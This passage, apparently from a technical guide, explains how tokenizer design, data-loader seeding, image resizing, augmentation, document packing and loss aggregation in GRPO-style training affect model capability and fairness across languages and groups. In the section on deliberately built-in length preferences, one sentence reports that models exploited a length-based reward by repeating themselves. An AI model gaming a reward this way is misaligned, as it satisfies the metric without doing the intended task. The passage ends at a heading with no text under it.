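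Suppose two models are untrained. One uses a tokenizer with 1,024 tokens that average two bytes each. It needs 10 bits per token, so it scores 5 bits per byte. The other uses a tokenizer with 65,536 tokens that average four bytes each. It needs 16 bits per token and scores 4 bits per byte, so it looks better before either model has learned anything. Schaeffer and Koyejo calculated this score for untrained models and found it was best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 on English web text, 504 on Hindi and 117,000 on Russian.

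The researchers also tested whether a lower bits-per-byte score means a more capable model. Across models with 85 different tokenizers, bits per byte had a correlation of 0.02 with accuracy on a grammar test and −0.30 with accuracy on math problems. The math correlation is in the expected direction but explains only 9% of the variation. Some people have also recommended unigram-normalized loss for comparing tokenizers, but it doesn't resolve the problem. An earlier paper reported a correlation of 0.989 between the two measures, but this was because larger models do better on both. After Schaeffer and Koyejo removed the effect of model size, the correlation was 0.057.

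This weakens the conclusions people can draw from the 25 pairs. The English-only tokenizer needs more tokens for most languages, so part of its bad score may reflect how it splits text rather than what the model learned. Meister and colleagues found that accuracy on a grammar test varied more between tokenizers than between seeds in 21 of 24 languages, although for many of those languages the test has too few questions to be precise. The choice of tokenizer seems to matter for each language, but a developer can't tell from a change of 0.02 bits per byte how many more mistakes users will see.

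### Rare tokens, numbers and pronouns

A tokenizer's training text can contain strings that rarely or never appear in the model's training data. Each still gets a token and a list of numbers to represent it, but training hardly adjusts those numbers, and the model may behave strangely when the token appears in a prompt. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found that typically 0.1–1% of a model's vocabulary was severely under-trained. For a vocabulary of 128,000, that is between 128 and 1,280 tokens.

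Giving a language more tokens can backfire. Meister and colleagues trained a tokenizer that reversed the usual shares, so that Tamil, which had the least text in the model's training data, had the most in the tokenizer's. Tamil's score got worse by 0.267 bits per byte, more than any other language's. The harm was about half as large when the model's training data contained no repeated documents. The researchers suspect that the model had too little Tamil text to learn the extra tokens.

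How a tokenizer splits digits can affect a model's arithmetic. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left splits 5000000 into "500", "000" and "0". Adding 6000000 gives 11000000, which becomes "110", "000" and "00", so the digits of the answer don't line up with those of the question. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization Counts*, put commas into numbers to force grouping from the right. This raised accuracy on addition by roughly 20 percentage points for GPT-3.5, an older model, when it answered without working through the steps. Meister and colleagues found that building right-to-left grouping into the tokenizer made no clear difference to bits per byte. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because ordinary text contains little arithmetic.

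Rare pronouns have the same problem as rare languages. "She" and "his" are common enough to become single tokens, while BPE tends to split neopronouns such as "xe" and "xyr", which some non-binary people use. Ovalle and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Matters*, linked this splitting to models using the wrong pronouns for people. They gave neopronouns their own tokens and changed the fine-tuning so that the model reused what it had learned about common pronouns. Accuracy with neopronouns rose to 58.4%, from 14.1% with ordinary fine-tuning. This gain can't be attributed to the new tokens alone, and the model still misgendered people often, getting neopronouns wrong about four times in ten.

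### Why teams borrow tokenizers

*Beyond Text Compression* (Lotz, Lopes and colleagues, 2025) suggests that teams borrow tokenizers because designing and testing a new one takes a lot of resources. Developers rarely document their reasons. Meta's OPT used the tokenizer from GPT-2, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini used the one from Llama 2, and Llama 3 built on the one from GPT-4. A borrowed vocabulary reflects the mix of languages in the data the tokenizer was trained on, and its rare tokens may be even rarer in the new model's training data.

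Testing in English is unlikely to reveal the problem. Lotz and colleagues trained models with six existing tokenizers, mostly on English text, and found little consistent difference on English tasks. In translation, the differences were large and persisted as models grew. A nominally 350-million-parameter model with a multilingual tokenizer had an average translation error of 8.7, compared with 9.6 for a 2.7-billion-parameter model with GPT-2's tokenizer. The multilingual vocabulary brought the small model to 566 million parameters, so the difference in size was somewhat smaller than the nominal figures imply. A 2.7-billion-parameter model with Phi-3-mini's tokenizer, which is also designed mainly for English, did better than either, with an error of 7.2.

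### Repairing the vocabulary

The simplest fix is to include more of the language in the tokenizer's training text. Serval trained tokenizers with 50,000 tokens on different mixes of French and English. Raising the French share from zero to 25% cut the French premium from about 1.82 to 1.17. Going from 25% to 75% reduced French token counts by only another 2.3% and increased English counts by 3.8%. This is encouraging for a two-language tokenizer, but one that covers 50 languages can't give each a quarter of the text. Serval's own French–English tokenizer used 11.5% fewer tokens than Mistral's on French but 30–38% more on Spanish and German.

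*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) changes how the software chooses merges. Before each merge, the software uses a small set of texts translated into every language to find the language it currently compresses worst, then merges the most common pair in that language. If the translated texts take 2,000 tokens in English and 6,000 in Hindi, the next merge comes from Hindi. The method reduced inequality in token counts between languages by up to 89%, with almost no increase in the total number of tokens and no consistent loss of accuracy on 12 benchmarks.

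Parity-aware BPE needs the translated texts as well as training text labeled by language, and the software can keep picking a language that it can't compress any further unless developers limit how often it picks each one. In the one pair of the October 2026 study that compared it directly with ordinary BPE, it raised the average by 0.0200 bits per byte, a slightly worse prediction score. A version that starts with ordinary merges and limits repeated picks improved on the basic method by 0.0084 in a separate pair. A developer may reasonably accept a slightly worse score to make prices fairer, but should check accuracy in the affected languages first.

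Changing the tokenizer of a finished model is harder. Churchill and Skiena added single tokens for characters that Llama 3.2 had split into several pieces, and estimated the numbers that represent each new token without retraining the model. For 12 languages, the model's internal representation of a sentence often stayed similar, but this doesn't show that its answers would be equally good. When Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's tokenizer, the French premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43.

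Comparing tokenizers before training begins takes much less compute. Meister and colleagues used nine statistics, such as tokens per word, to predict which of two tokenizers would lead to the better average score across 31 languages. The predictions were right 73.5% of the time with one value of each statistic per tokenizer, and 89% of the time with a separate value for each language. They recommend using these statistics only to narrow down the candidates. A team can also convert sample text into tokens and back again, in code and in every language it plans to serve, and check that nothing has changed. That would catch both the missing left brace and the unknown tokens that make a language appear to need fewer tokens than it does.

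## Data loaders and preprocessing: what the model is actually shown

A data loader shuffles and batches the examples. It also prepares them, usually in several parallel worker processes. Preparing a photograph means resizing it and often augmenting it, which means changing it at random, for example by cropping or rotating it, so that the model rarely receives exactly the same picture twice. Preparing text means joining tokenized documents and cutting them into fixed-length sequences. For tables, this stage includes filling in missing values, which an earlier section covered.

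Faults in data loading and preprocessing rarely stop a training run. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide to training language models, lists "2 a.m. dataloader debugging sessions" among the things that published research leaves out. Researchers have mostly measured how loading and preprocessing choices affect capability. Augmentation is the only such choice with much evidence on who gains and who loses from it.

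### Workers that repeat the same random numbers

Many projects use PyTorch to run the workers but draw the random numbers for augmentation from NumPy, a numerical library. In April 2021, Tanel Pärnamaa pointed out on Reddit that this combination can produce identical augmentations in every worker. On Linux, each worker starts as a copy of the main program, including the state of NumPy's random number generator, so the workers all draw the same numbers. PyTorch gave each worker a different seed for PyTorch's own generator but did not reseed NumPy's.

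Suppose four workers each prepare batches of 32 images and rotate every image by a random angle. If worker 1 rotates its first three images by 12°, −7° and 25°, workers 2, 3 and 4 rotate their first three by the same angles. The first four batches contain 128 images but only 32 different angles. An epoch (one pass through the data) of 1,000 batches contains 32,000 images but only 8,000 angles. PyTorch normally starts new workers for each epoch, so every epoch repeats the same 8,000 angles unless the main program has used NumPy's generator in between.

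The fault does more harm if the loader doesn't shuffle the images, because every image then gets the same angle in every epoch and the augmentation adds no variety after the first. With shuffling, each image will usually get a new angle in the next epoch, and eight thousand angles cover the range well. Training looks normal either way. *the quest for prng*, a blog post about the fault, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's comment that bugs in deep learning "silently make results slightly worse". Nobody seems to have checked whether this fault makes results worse for some groups than for others.

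Hardly anyone who writes a random rotation wants four workers to use the same angle, even though each component works as designed and the same post argues that the behavior is a feature, not a bug.

The fix is to give each worker its own NumPy seed. SeisBench, a machine learning library for seismology, includes a short function that derives one from the seed PyTorch assigns to the worker. Since version 1.9, released in 2021, PyTorch has done this automatically for NumPy's global generator. But if a project creates a separate generator before the workers start, each worker still gets a copy of it. Printing each worker's first random number reveals the problem in seconds. According to the documentation for Albumentations, an augmentation library, augmentation and the loader have separate seeds, so reproducing a run requires setting both.

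### Resizing images

Shrinking a picture means throwing away pixels. If a row of pixels alternates between black and white, keeping every second one gives solid black or solid white. Blurring the row first gives gray, which is closer to what a person would see from a distance. Too little blurring causes false patterns, called aliasing, and the more a picture is shrunk, the wider the blur has to be.

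Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the Python image library PIL widened the blur as it should when shrinking images. OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch did not by default, though TensorFlow 2 had an option to do so.

This affected the most common score for image generators, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The software shrinks or enlarges real and generated images to 299 by 299 pixels, uses a neural network to turn each into a list of numbers, and compares the two sets:

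FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ is the average of each set's lists, Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in those lists vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better, and identical sets score 0.

The researchers used a set of face photographs shrunk with PIL's bicubic method as the reference. They compared these with the same photographs shrunk in other ways and with faces from the image generator StyleGAN2.

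| Method used on the second set | FID of the same photographs | FID of StyleGAN2's faces |
|---|---|---|
| PIL bicubic | 0 | 2.98 |
| PIL bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 |
| No blurring | 7.43 | 10.67 |

Recent generators typically differed by less than 1 point on these faces, so a mismatch in resizing could easily reverse a ranking. A mismatch can arise when one team publishes measurements of the real photographs and another resizes its generated images with a different library.

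Using the same library for both sets makes the scores comparable, but it can hide poor resizing. When PyTorch's method was used for both, StyleGAN2's FID improved from 2.98 to 2.75. Resizing the training images had a similar effect. Generators trained on photographs shrunk with PyTorch averaged 5.13, compared with 6.21 for those trained on PIL's cleaner versions, so a developer who chose the preprocessing by FID would pick the worse method. Parmar and colleagues suspect that the cleaner photographs are harder to imitate because they retain more detail.

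Compression causes similar problems. Saving small face photographs as JPEGs at PIL's default quality of 75 gave them an FID of about 21 against the originals, though the two sets look almost identical. Compressing the output of a generator trained on JPEG photographs of churches improved its FID from 4.00 to 3.48 without any change to the model.

The researchers released clean-fid, a tool that standardizes the resizing, and they recommend storing training images as lossless PNGs. They measured only image quality. Hair and glasses looked noisier with the fixed-width blur, so the effect might differ between groups of people, but they didn't test for this.

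### Random crops and weight decay

Random cropping cuts a rectangle out of each training photograph and resizes it to the standard size. The usual default allows the rectangle to cover as little as 8% of the picture. For *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50, a common classifier, on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection with different minimum crop sizes, averaging 20 models for each setting. Allowing smaller crops raised average accuracy, which reached 77.14% at the default. But accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on barn spiders and from 62% to 40% on academic gowns.

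A crop keeps the photograph's label whether or not the object is still in view, so a crop labeled "academic gown" may contain only the mortarboard. For some classes, existing models could recognize the object from 8% of the picture, while for others accuracy began to fall when about half the picture was gone.

Weight decay takes no account of what is in a picture. It adds a penalty to the loss,

loss + γ × (sum of the squared weights)

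which discourages large weights, and γ sets its strength. It still affected classes differently. With ResNet-50, a statistical test at the 95% level found evidence that weight decay had failed to raise accuracy in 30.3% of classes. The figure for cropping was 4.5%, or 45 classes, which is weak evidence because a test at that level could flag up to 50 of 1,000 classes by chance. At the 99% level, cropping still failed in 26 classes, where chance would explain about 10. Two newer designs, ConvNeXt-Tiny and a small vision transformer, had no more failures from cropping than chance could produce. Weight decay failed to help 78.8% of classes in ConvNeXt-Tiny, which looks more like a setting that suited the model badly than one that sacrificed a few classes for the rest.

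The effect can carry over to a new task. Balestriero and colleagues froze their ImageNet models and trained only a final layer to recognize 10,000 kinds of plants and animals. Cropping during the original training lowered accuracy on one of these classes from 70% to 30%. That is a single class, but a team that downloads a model would have no reason to look for such a drop.

Later work found that the ImageNet losses were smaller than they seemed. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even if it shows several objects or fits two classes. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) rescored the models, counting any reasonable label as correct. Accuracy on barn spiders was then highest with the strongest cropping, so the best-known example of a loss is largely a labeling problem. The average loss in the 50 worst-affected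 classes fell from about 5 points to 1, and the number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37.

The remaining losses mostly involved similar objects, such as frying pans and woks, though about 10% of the confusions were between unrelated things, such as bath towels and pillows. Classes with fewer training photographs may also be at greater risk, since 21% of them were among the worst affected.

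Balestriero and colleagues had tried turning cropping off for the classes it harmed, but this didn't help. The reason, according to Kirichenko and colleagues, is that a tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, so the model learns to answer "car" when it sees a wheel, and accuracy on the "wheel" class falls. Their remedy is to crop classes like "car" less tightly. They did this for the 50 classes with the largest increase in images wrongly assigned to them as cropping got stronger. The table gives accuracy in percent, using ImageNet's original labels.

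| Cropping during training | All classes | 50 worst-affected classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (at least 60% of the picture) | 74.65 | 59.11 | 75.47 |
| Default (at least 8%) | 76.79 | 53.93 | 77.99 |
| Default, but off for harmed classes | 76.11 | 43.02 | 77.85 |
| Default, but milder for 50 classes that attract wrong answers | 76.68 | 56.34 | 77.75 |

The last option recovers nearly half of what the worst-affected classes lost and lowers average accuracy by 0.11 points. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that another method also reduced these effects on five datasets.

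Augmentation can also widen gaps between common and rare classes. *When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (2026) trained classifiers on pet breeds, some with few photographs. Without augmentation, accuracy was 12.8 points lower on the rare breeds than on the common ones. Traditional augmentation widened that gap by 15.7%, to about 14.8 points, and did so with all three random seeds. Adding pictures from a fine-tuned image generator, Stable Diffusion, narrowed it to 11.1 points.

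There is less evidence about groups of people than about spiders and cat breeds. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tested two kinds of augmentation on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The accuracy gap between groups was 6.76 points with standard training, 6.80 with RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotation, and 6.90 with Mixup, which blends pairs of photographs. These differences are well within the variation between runs. Neither technique is random cropping, so it is still unknown whether the default crop treats groups of people differently.

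A team can check how augmentation affects each class in its own data. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two class by class, counting both the examples of each class that are misclassified and the examples of other classes that are mistaken for it. The same comparison works for demographic groups if the test data include group labels.

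### Cutting documents to length

Language models train on sequences of a fixed length, such as 2,048 tokens. Most documents are shorter, and filling the rest of each sequence with blanks would waste computing power. Developers therefore commonly join all the documents end to end and cut the result at regular intervals, even if a cut splits a document.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, illustrate this with five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens and sequences of 8 tokens. Joined together, they make 31 tokens, and the cuts after tokens 8, 16 and 24 split the first three documents. Their alternative, Best-fit Packing, splits only documents that are too long for one sequence. It then takes the pieces from longest to shortest and puts each into the sequence with the least room that can still hold it:

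1. The 14-token document becomes pieces of 8 and 6.
2. The pieces of 8, 7, 6 and 5 each start a sequence.
3. The 3-token document joins the 5, and the 2-token document joins the 6.

This also takes four sequences, with one blank, and splits only one document. On real datasets, it needed at most 0.003% more sequences than joining and cutting.

A cut can separate a statement from the text that supports it. If a cut falls between a variable's definition and its use, the model learns from the second sequence to use undefined names. Ding and colleagues trained code models with 7 billion parameters with and without Best-fit Packing. The method reduced the share of generated programs with an undefined name from 5.10% to 2.41% on one benchmark and from 9.52% to 3.97% on another. For text models with 13 billion parameters, it raised the average reading comprehension score from 46.7% to 48.9%.

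The study measured only capability, but there are two ways that cutting could affect people unequally. One is through the tokenizer. If the cuts fall at random, a document of n tokens that would fit into a sequence of length L gets cut with probability

(n − 1) / L

When training sequences are 2,048 tokens long, a 600-token English document has a 29% chance of being split between two sequences. Its translation into a language with a tokenization premium of 3 is 1,800 tokens long and has an 88% chance of being split. Best-fit Packing would keep both documents whole.

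The other is through rare facts. A few bad cuts may remove a fact that appears in three documents, but not one that appears in thousands. Ding and colleagues found a gain of 2.7 points on a set of hard science questions, which depend more on rare facts, and no significant change on an easier set. Information about small communities is often rare, though nobody has tested whether models lose more of it.

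### Attention across unrelated documents

A packed sequence might contain a recipe followed by a court ruling. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. By default it can attend to everything earlier in the sequence, so it can draw on the recipe when predicting the text of the ruling. A document mask restricts attention to the current document.

Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with and without the mask. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, the mask lowered average perplexity on new documents from 9.07 to 8.08 and raised accuracy on factual questions from 8.0% to 11.0%. Perplexity fell most on code, from 7.50 to 5.01. Training took about 4% longer with the mask.

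To see why, the researchers put two unrelated documents in one sequence. Even at the 256th token of the second document, models trained without the mask placed roughly half of their attention on the first document. Some of this may be harmless, because language models often attend heavily to the first token of a sequence, whatever that token is.

However, packing related documents into the same training sequence can help a model combine facts from them. Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, trained existing models further on Wikipedia articles, then asked them questions that required facts from several articles. They packed together articles that the benchmark had grouped around the same question. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters answered 56.7% correctly after seeing one article per sequence, 67.5% with six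 and 62.6% with ten. The benefit depended on attention between the articles and on regrouping them every epoch. Packing also took more computation, since a similar model had to process 5.5 million articles instead of 1.6 million when each sequence held eight.

These results are compatible. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), which concerns health records, treats what goes into a sequence and how far attention reaches as separate decisions. A mask is a sensible default when the loader packs documents at random, but a team that groups related documents has reason to test training without one.

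Recent models tend to use the mask. *KORMo* (2025), which describes a Korean model, compared four masking methods on a small test model and chose this one, but tested them only in English. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) uses it in a 100-billion-parameter model that reads text in both directions and, without the mask, could attend to the next document as well as the previous one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines it with cuts that fall in different places each epoch, so that a long document doesn't always break at the same sentence. These comparisons all concern capability, and none of the packing experiments above compared dialects or groups of people. Only the loss function, covered in the next section, determines how much each document's errors count.

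Whether a team gets the mask may depend on its library. PyTorch's fine-tuning library torchtune applies it automatically when packing is on. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns that, for some model designs, the software treats a whole batch as one sequence if information about document boundaries is missing. It gives no error or warning, because a check would interfere with a tool that speeds up training. A counterfactual test can catch a missing mask. The developer packs two documents into one sequence, replaces the first with another of the same length, and checks that the model's predictions for the second stay the same, apart from rounding.

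## Loss functions: how averaging changes what is learned

A language model's loss is computed for each token, but the optimizer, the software that adjusts the weights, needs one number for the whole batch. The rule for combining the per-token losses is called loss aggregation. Most code either sums or averages them, and PyTorch's standard loss function for predicting tokens averages by default.

Within a single batch, it makes little difference whether the software adds the token losses or averages them. The mean is the sum divided by the number of tokens, so both push the weights in the same direction, and developers tune the step size separately. The choice matters when batches vary in length. Suppose one batch has 100 tokens and the next has 900. If the software adds the losses, every token counts the same and the longer batch has about nine times the influence. If it averages them, the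 two batches have about the same influence, so a token in the short batch counts nine times as much as a token in the long one.

Averaging the loss also requires choosing a unit, and neither tokens nor documents are a neutral choice. Suppose a 600-token English document has a 1,800-token translation in a language with a tokenization premium of 3. If the software averages over all 2,400 tokens, the translation gets three times the weight of the original. If it averages within each document first, the two documents count equally, but each token of the translation gets a third of the weight of a token in the original.

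### The gradient accumulation fault

A large batch often doesn't fit into a chip's memory. Gradient accumulation splits the batch into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each in turn, and updates the weights only after the last one. The result should match that of processing the whole batch at once, but in October 2024 developers found that it didn't in several common libraries, including Hugging Face's Transformers.

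The software averaged the loss within each micro-batch and then averaged those averages. With micro-batches of 100 and 900 tokens, the correct weight for every token is 1/1,000. Under the fault, the weights were

short micro-batch: ½ × 1/100 = 1/200

long micro-batch: ½ × 1/900 = 1/1,800

Each token in the short micro-batch therefore had nine times the weight of a token in the long one. The reported loss was also wrong. If the average loss is 3.0 in the short micro-batch and 2.0 in the long one, the true average is 2.1, but the faulty code gives 2.5. Because 2.5 is a plausible loss, the error is noticeable only if someone also runs the batch in one piece and compares the results.

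The fault has no effect when all micro-batches contain the same number of tokens, as they do when the data loader packs documents into sequences of fixed length. It matters most in fine-tuning, where answers vary in length. In the extreme case where each micro-batch holds one answer, a 20-token refusal and a 1,000-token explanation get equal weight, so each token of the refusal counts 50 times as much as each token of the explanation. This could plausibly change how readily a model refuses, but measuring the change would require a controlled comparison.

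The fix is to count the tokens in all the micro-batches first, then add up the losses and divide once by that count. The same problem arises when several chips each average their own share of a batch. TRL, Hugging Face's library for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, inherits a setting that counts tokens across chips before averaging. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* lists this setting as off by default in version 0.14.0, and a later version of the company's *TRL documentation* lists it as on.

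### How GRPO weights each answer

In reinforcement learning, the same choice affects how strongly training rewards or penalizes each answer. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question.
2. A grader gives each answer a reward, R. For math problems this is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.
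3. The software computes each answer's advantage, Â, which measures how much better it did than the group: Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R), where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. It raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in answers with a negative one.

Training maximizes this objective, averaged over questions:

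(1/G) × Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) × Σₜ min[ρᵢₜÂᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âᵢ]

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability the model now gives to token t of that answer, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. The clip function keeps the ratio within ε of 1 (ε is often 0.2), which limits how much one batch can change the model. The original method also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Before the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1, so the clipping has no effect and each token's weight is Âᵢ / (G × |oᵢ|).

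*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that dividing by the answer's length and dividing by the standard deviation both bias the training.

Dividing by length reduces the penalty per token for longer wrong answers. If we ignore the factor of G, a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens and −0.001 per token if it has 1,000. This favors longer answers when the model is wrong. Among correct answers, it favors shorter ones, because they get a larger boost per token.

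Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. If four of eight answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles every advantage. If one or seven are correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division triples every advantage. Very hard and very easy questions therefore gain weight relative to middling ones, but they still have less weight overall because most advantages in a lopsided group are small. Ignoring signs, the advantages in the one-in-eight group add up to 44% of those in the four-in-eight group before the division and 66% after it.

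The division has another effect when rewards can take values other than 0 and 1. If two answers get 0.50 and 0.51, their advantages after scaling are −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1. A grader's trivial preference, perhaps for a certain layout, can then influence training as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

### What Liu and colleagues found

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first being fine-tuned on worked examples, wrote longer and longer answers during training. Many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues suggested that the division by length might explain part of the growth.

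To test this, they removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". They used each method to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on questions from the MATH dataset, then tested the trained models on five math benchmarks. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising, but only under GRPO did they keep growing after the reward began to level off. On the benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave substantially shorter wrong answers, and it reasoned about as well as the one trained with GRPO.

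A second comparison used the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model after extra training on mathematical text. Under GRPO, reward and response length again rose together, which a reader could easily mistake for the emergence of long reasoning. Dr. GRPO largely prevented the growth in length.

These results support the claim that the averaging rule caused some of the growth in answer length, but not all of it, because answers also lengthened under Dr. GRPO. Both models were small, and the evidence is mostly training curves. The researchers did not retrain DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so the results don't show how much of its growth was an artifact. They did find that its unmodified base model already wrote phrases like "Aha!" and "wait", and that self-reflection in the trained model did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

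In the paper's best-known result, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight chips correctly answered 13 of the 30 questions (43.3%) on AIME 2024, a math competition. This score doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the starting model and the choice of training questions also contributed to it.

### The same fault in older code

GRPO's formula includes the division by length, but the formula for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies, adds up the terms for all tokens without dividing by anything. Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) and found that all five divided by the length of the answer anyway, a mismatch that existed before GRPO was published.

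SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced the growth in answer length using PPO, whose formula has no length bias. But their code did have the bias, so their results can't rule out the averaging rule as a cause.

Liu and colleagues guess that the habit of averaging came from pretraining, where packed sequences all have the same length. Averaging there divides by a constant, which only keeps the numbers in a convenient range. In reinforcement learning, answers vary in length, so the same line of code introduces a preference about length. This is speculation about what programmers were thinking, but it fits the pattern of someone carrying a reasonable default into a setting where its justification no longer holds.

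The fix is to change one line of code so that it divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length, instead of by the number of tokens in the answer.

### Three aggregation rules compared

Developers now mostly choose among three aggregation rules. The original GRPO uses per-sequence aggregation. DAPO, another 2025 variant of GRPO, introduced per-token aggregation, which divides by the total number of tokens in the batch. Dr. GRPO uses fixed-length aggregation.

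Suppose a group has two correct answers (300 and 600 tokens), each with an advantage of +1, and two wrong answers (100 and 1,000 tokens), each with an advantage of −1. The length limit is 3,000 tokens. The table shows the weight of each token in the wrong answers.

| Rule | What the software divides by | Wrong answer, 100 tokens | Wrong answer, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-sequence | The answer's own length, then 4 answers | −0.0025 | −0.00025 |
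| Per-token | All 2,000 tokens in the group | −0.0005 | −0.0005 |
| Fixed-length | 3,000 tokens × 4 answers | −0.000083 | −0.000083 |

(The small numbers in the last row don't matter much, since a developer can make up for a constant factor by changing the step size.)

Under per-sequence aggregation, both wrong answers in the table have a total weight of −0.25, which seems fair. Under the other two rules, the long answer has ten times the total weight of the short one, so per-token aggregation could look like the biased rule.

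The way to settle it is to ask which rule follows the stated objective, which is to raise the expected reward. The gradient of the expected reward is the average, over the answers the model might give, of

(R − mean reward) × Σₜ ∇ log π(oₜ)

where π(oₜ) is the probability of token t given everything before it, and ∇ stands for the gradient. The sum is there because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Nothing in it divides by length. A longer answer gets more total weight because the model made more choices in producing it.

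A toy case shows the problem with dividing by length. Suppose a model gives a correct 100-token answer half the time, a wrong 100-token answer a quarter of the time and a wrong 1,000-token answer a quarter of the time, and training can adjust a score for each of the three directly. The true gradient lowers the scores of both wrong answers equally. Dividing by length lowers the short wrong answer's score about 3.8 times as much as the long one's, so long answers make up a growing share of the model's mistakes. This matches the source and direction of the bias that Liu and colleagues describe.

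Per-token aggregation is harder to classify, and the current version of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* describes it inconsistently. One passage says that it reduces the length bias without eliminating it, and another says that DAPO's developers introduced it to eliminate the bias. All answers in a batch share the same divisor, the batch's total token count, so there is no bias within a batch. But a long answer increases that divisor. If the other seven answers in a batch of eight average 500 tokens, adding a 1,000-token answer brings the total to 4,500, and adding a 100-token answer brings it to 3,600. Each token of the long answer therefore gets 20% less weight than each token of the short one, compared with 90% less under per-sequence aggregation. In a batch of 512 answers, the difference is only about 0.4%, so the bias is too small to worry about when batches are large.

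None of this applies directly to ordinary training on text, where there is no expected reward to compare the rules with, but the tokenizer matters in both cases. If a model gives the same wrong answer in English and in a language that needs three times as many tokens, per-sequence aggregation penalizes each token of the second answer a third as much. This follows from the formula, but whether it leads models to produce more needlessly long answers in some languages is an open question.

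### When the bias is small, or wanted

The case against GRPO's two divisions is less settled in practice than the algebra suggests. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recounts that DAPO's developers reported beating DeepSeek-R1-Zero on AIME with half the training steps, while their plain GRPO baseline scored far lower and collapsed. But Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists five components of DAPO, and the averaging rule is only one of them. Others give more room to raise the probability of unlikely tokens, penalize overlong answers and change which questions the model trains on. Comparing the full method with plain GRPO therefore can't show how much the averaging contributed.

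Some later methods kept the division by length. The Qwen team's SAPO, which replaces GRPO's hard clipping with a gradual version, still averages within each answer, according to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's recipe for another variant, GSPO, also uses per-sequence aggregation. This suggests that the length bias does not always do serious damage.

Other researchers have deliberately built in a preference that runs in the same direction as GRPO's accidental bias. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, as Hugging Face summarizes it, proposes a reward that favors short answers among the correct ones and penalizes long answers less among the wrong ones, so that a model that can't yet solve a problem keeps exploring. Models learned to exploit this by repeating themselves, so the method also penalizes repetition. Unlike GRPO's bias, this preference was documented and checked for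 side effects.

Researchers also disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues recommend no scaling. The Lite PPO paper found that dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, together with per-token aggregation, consistently did better than GRPO and DAPO. Batch scaling scales all questions by the same amount, so it avoids the difficulty bias while keeping the size of updates steady. Hugging Face warns that without any scaling, the size of each update depends on the raw rewards and on which questions are in the batch.

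Other settings can affect answer length more than the averaging rule does. TRL's default limit was 256 tokens per answer in version 0.14.0, and it is the same in the documentation from around version 1.6.0. A model that reasons step by step will often hit that limit before it reaches a final answer, and a grader that looks for the final answer will usually give it a score of 0. TRL also includes these cut-off answers in the loss by default, so training penalizes them as mistakes and pushes the model toward shorter answers. If a model's answers get shorter during training, these defaults may be the cause, rather than anything the model has learned about mathematics.

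Average length alone won't separate these causes. TRL records the average, minimum and maximum answer length and the share of answers that hit the limit, but the metrics it lists don't separate correct answers from wrong ones. Measuring the two groups separately exposed the problem in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and it takes only a few lines of code.

### How TRL's defaults changed

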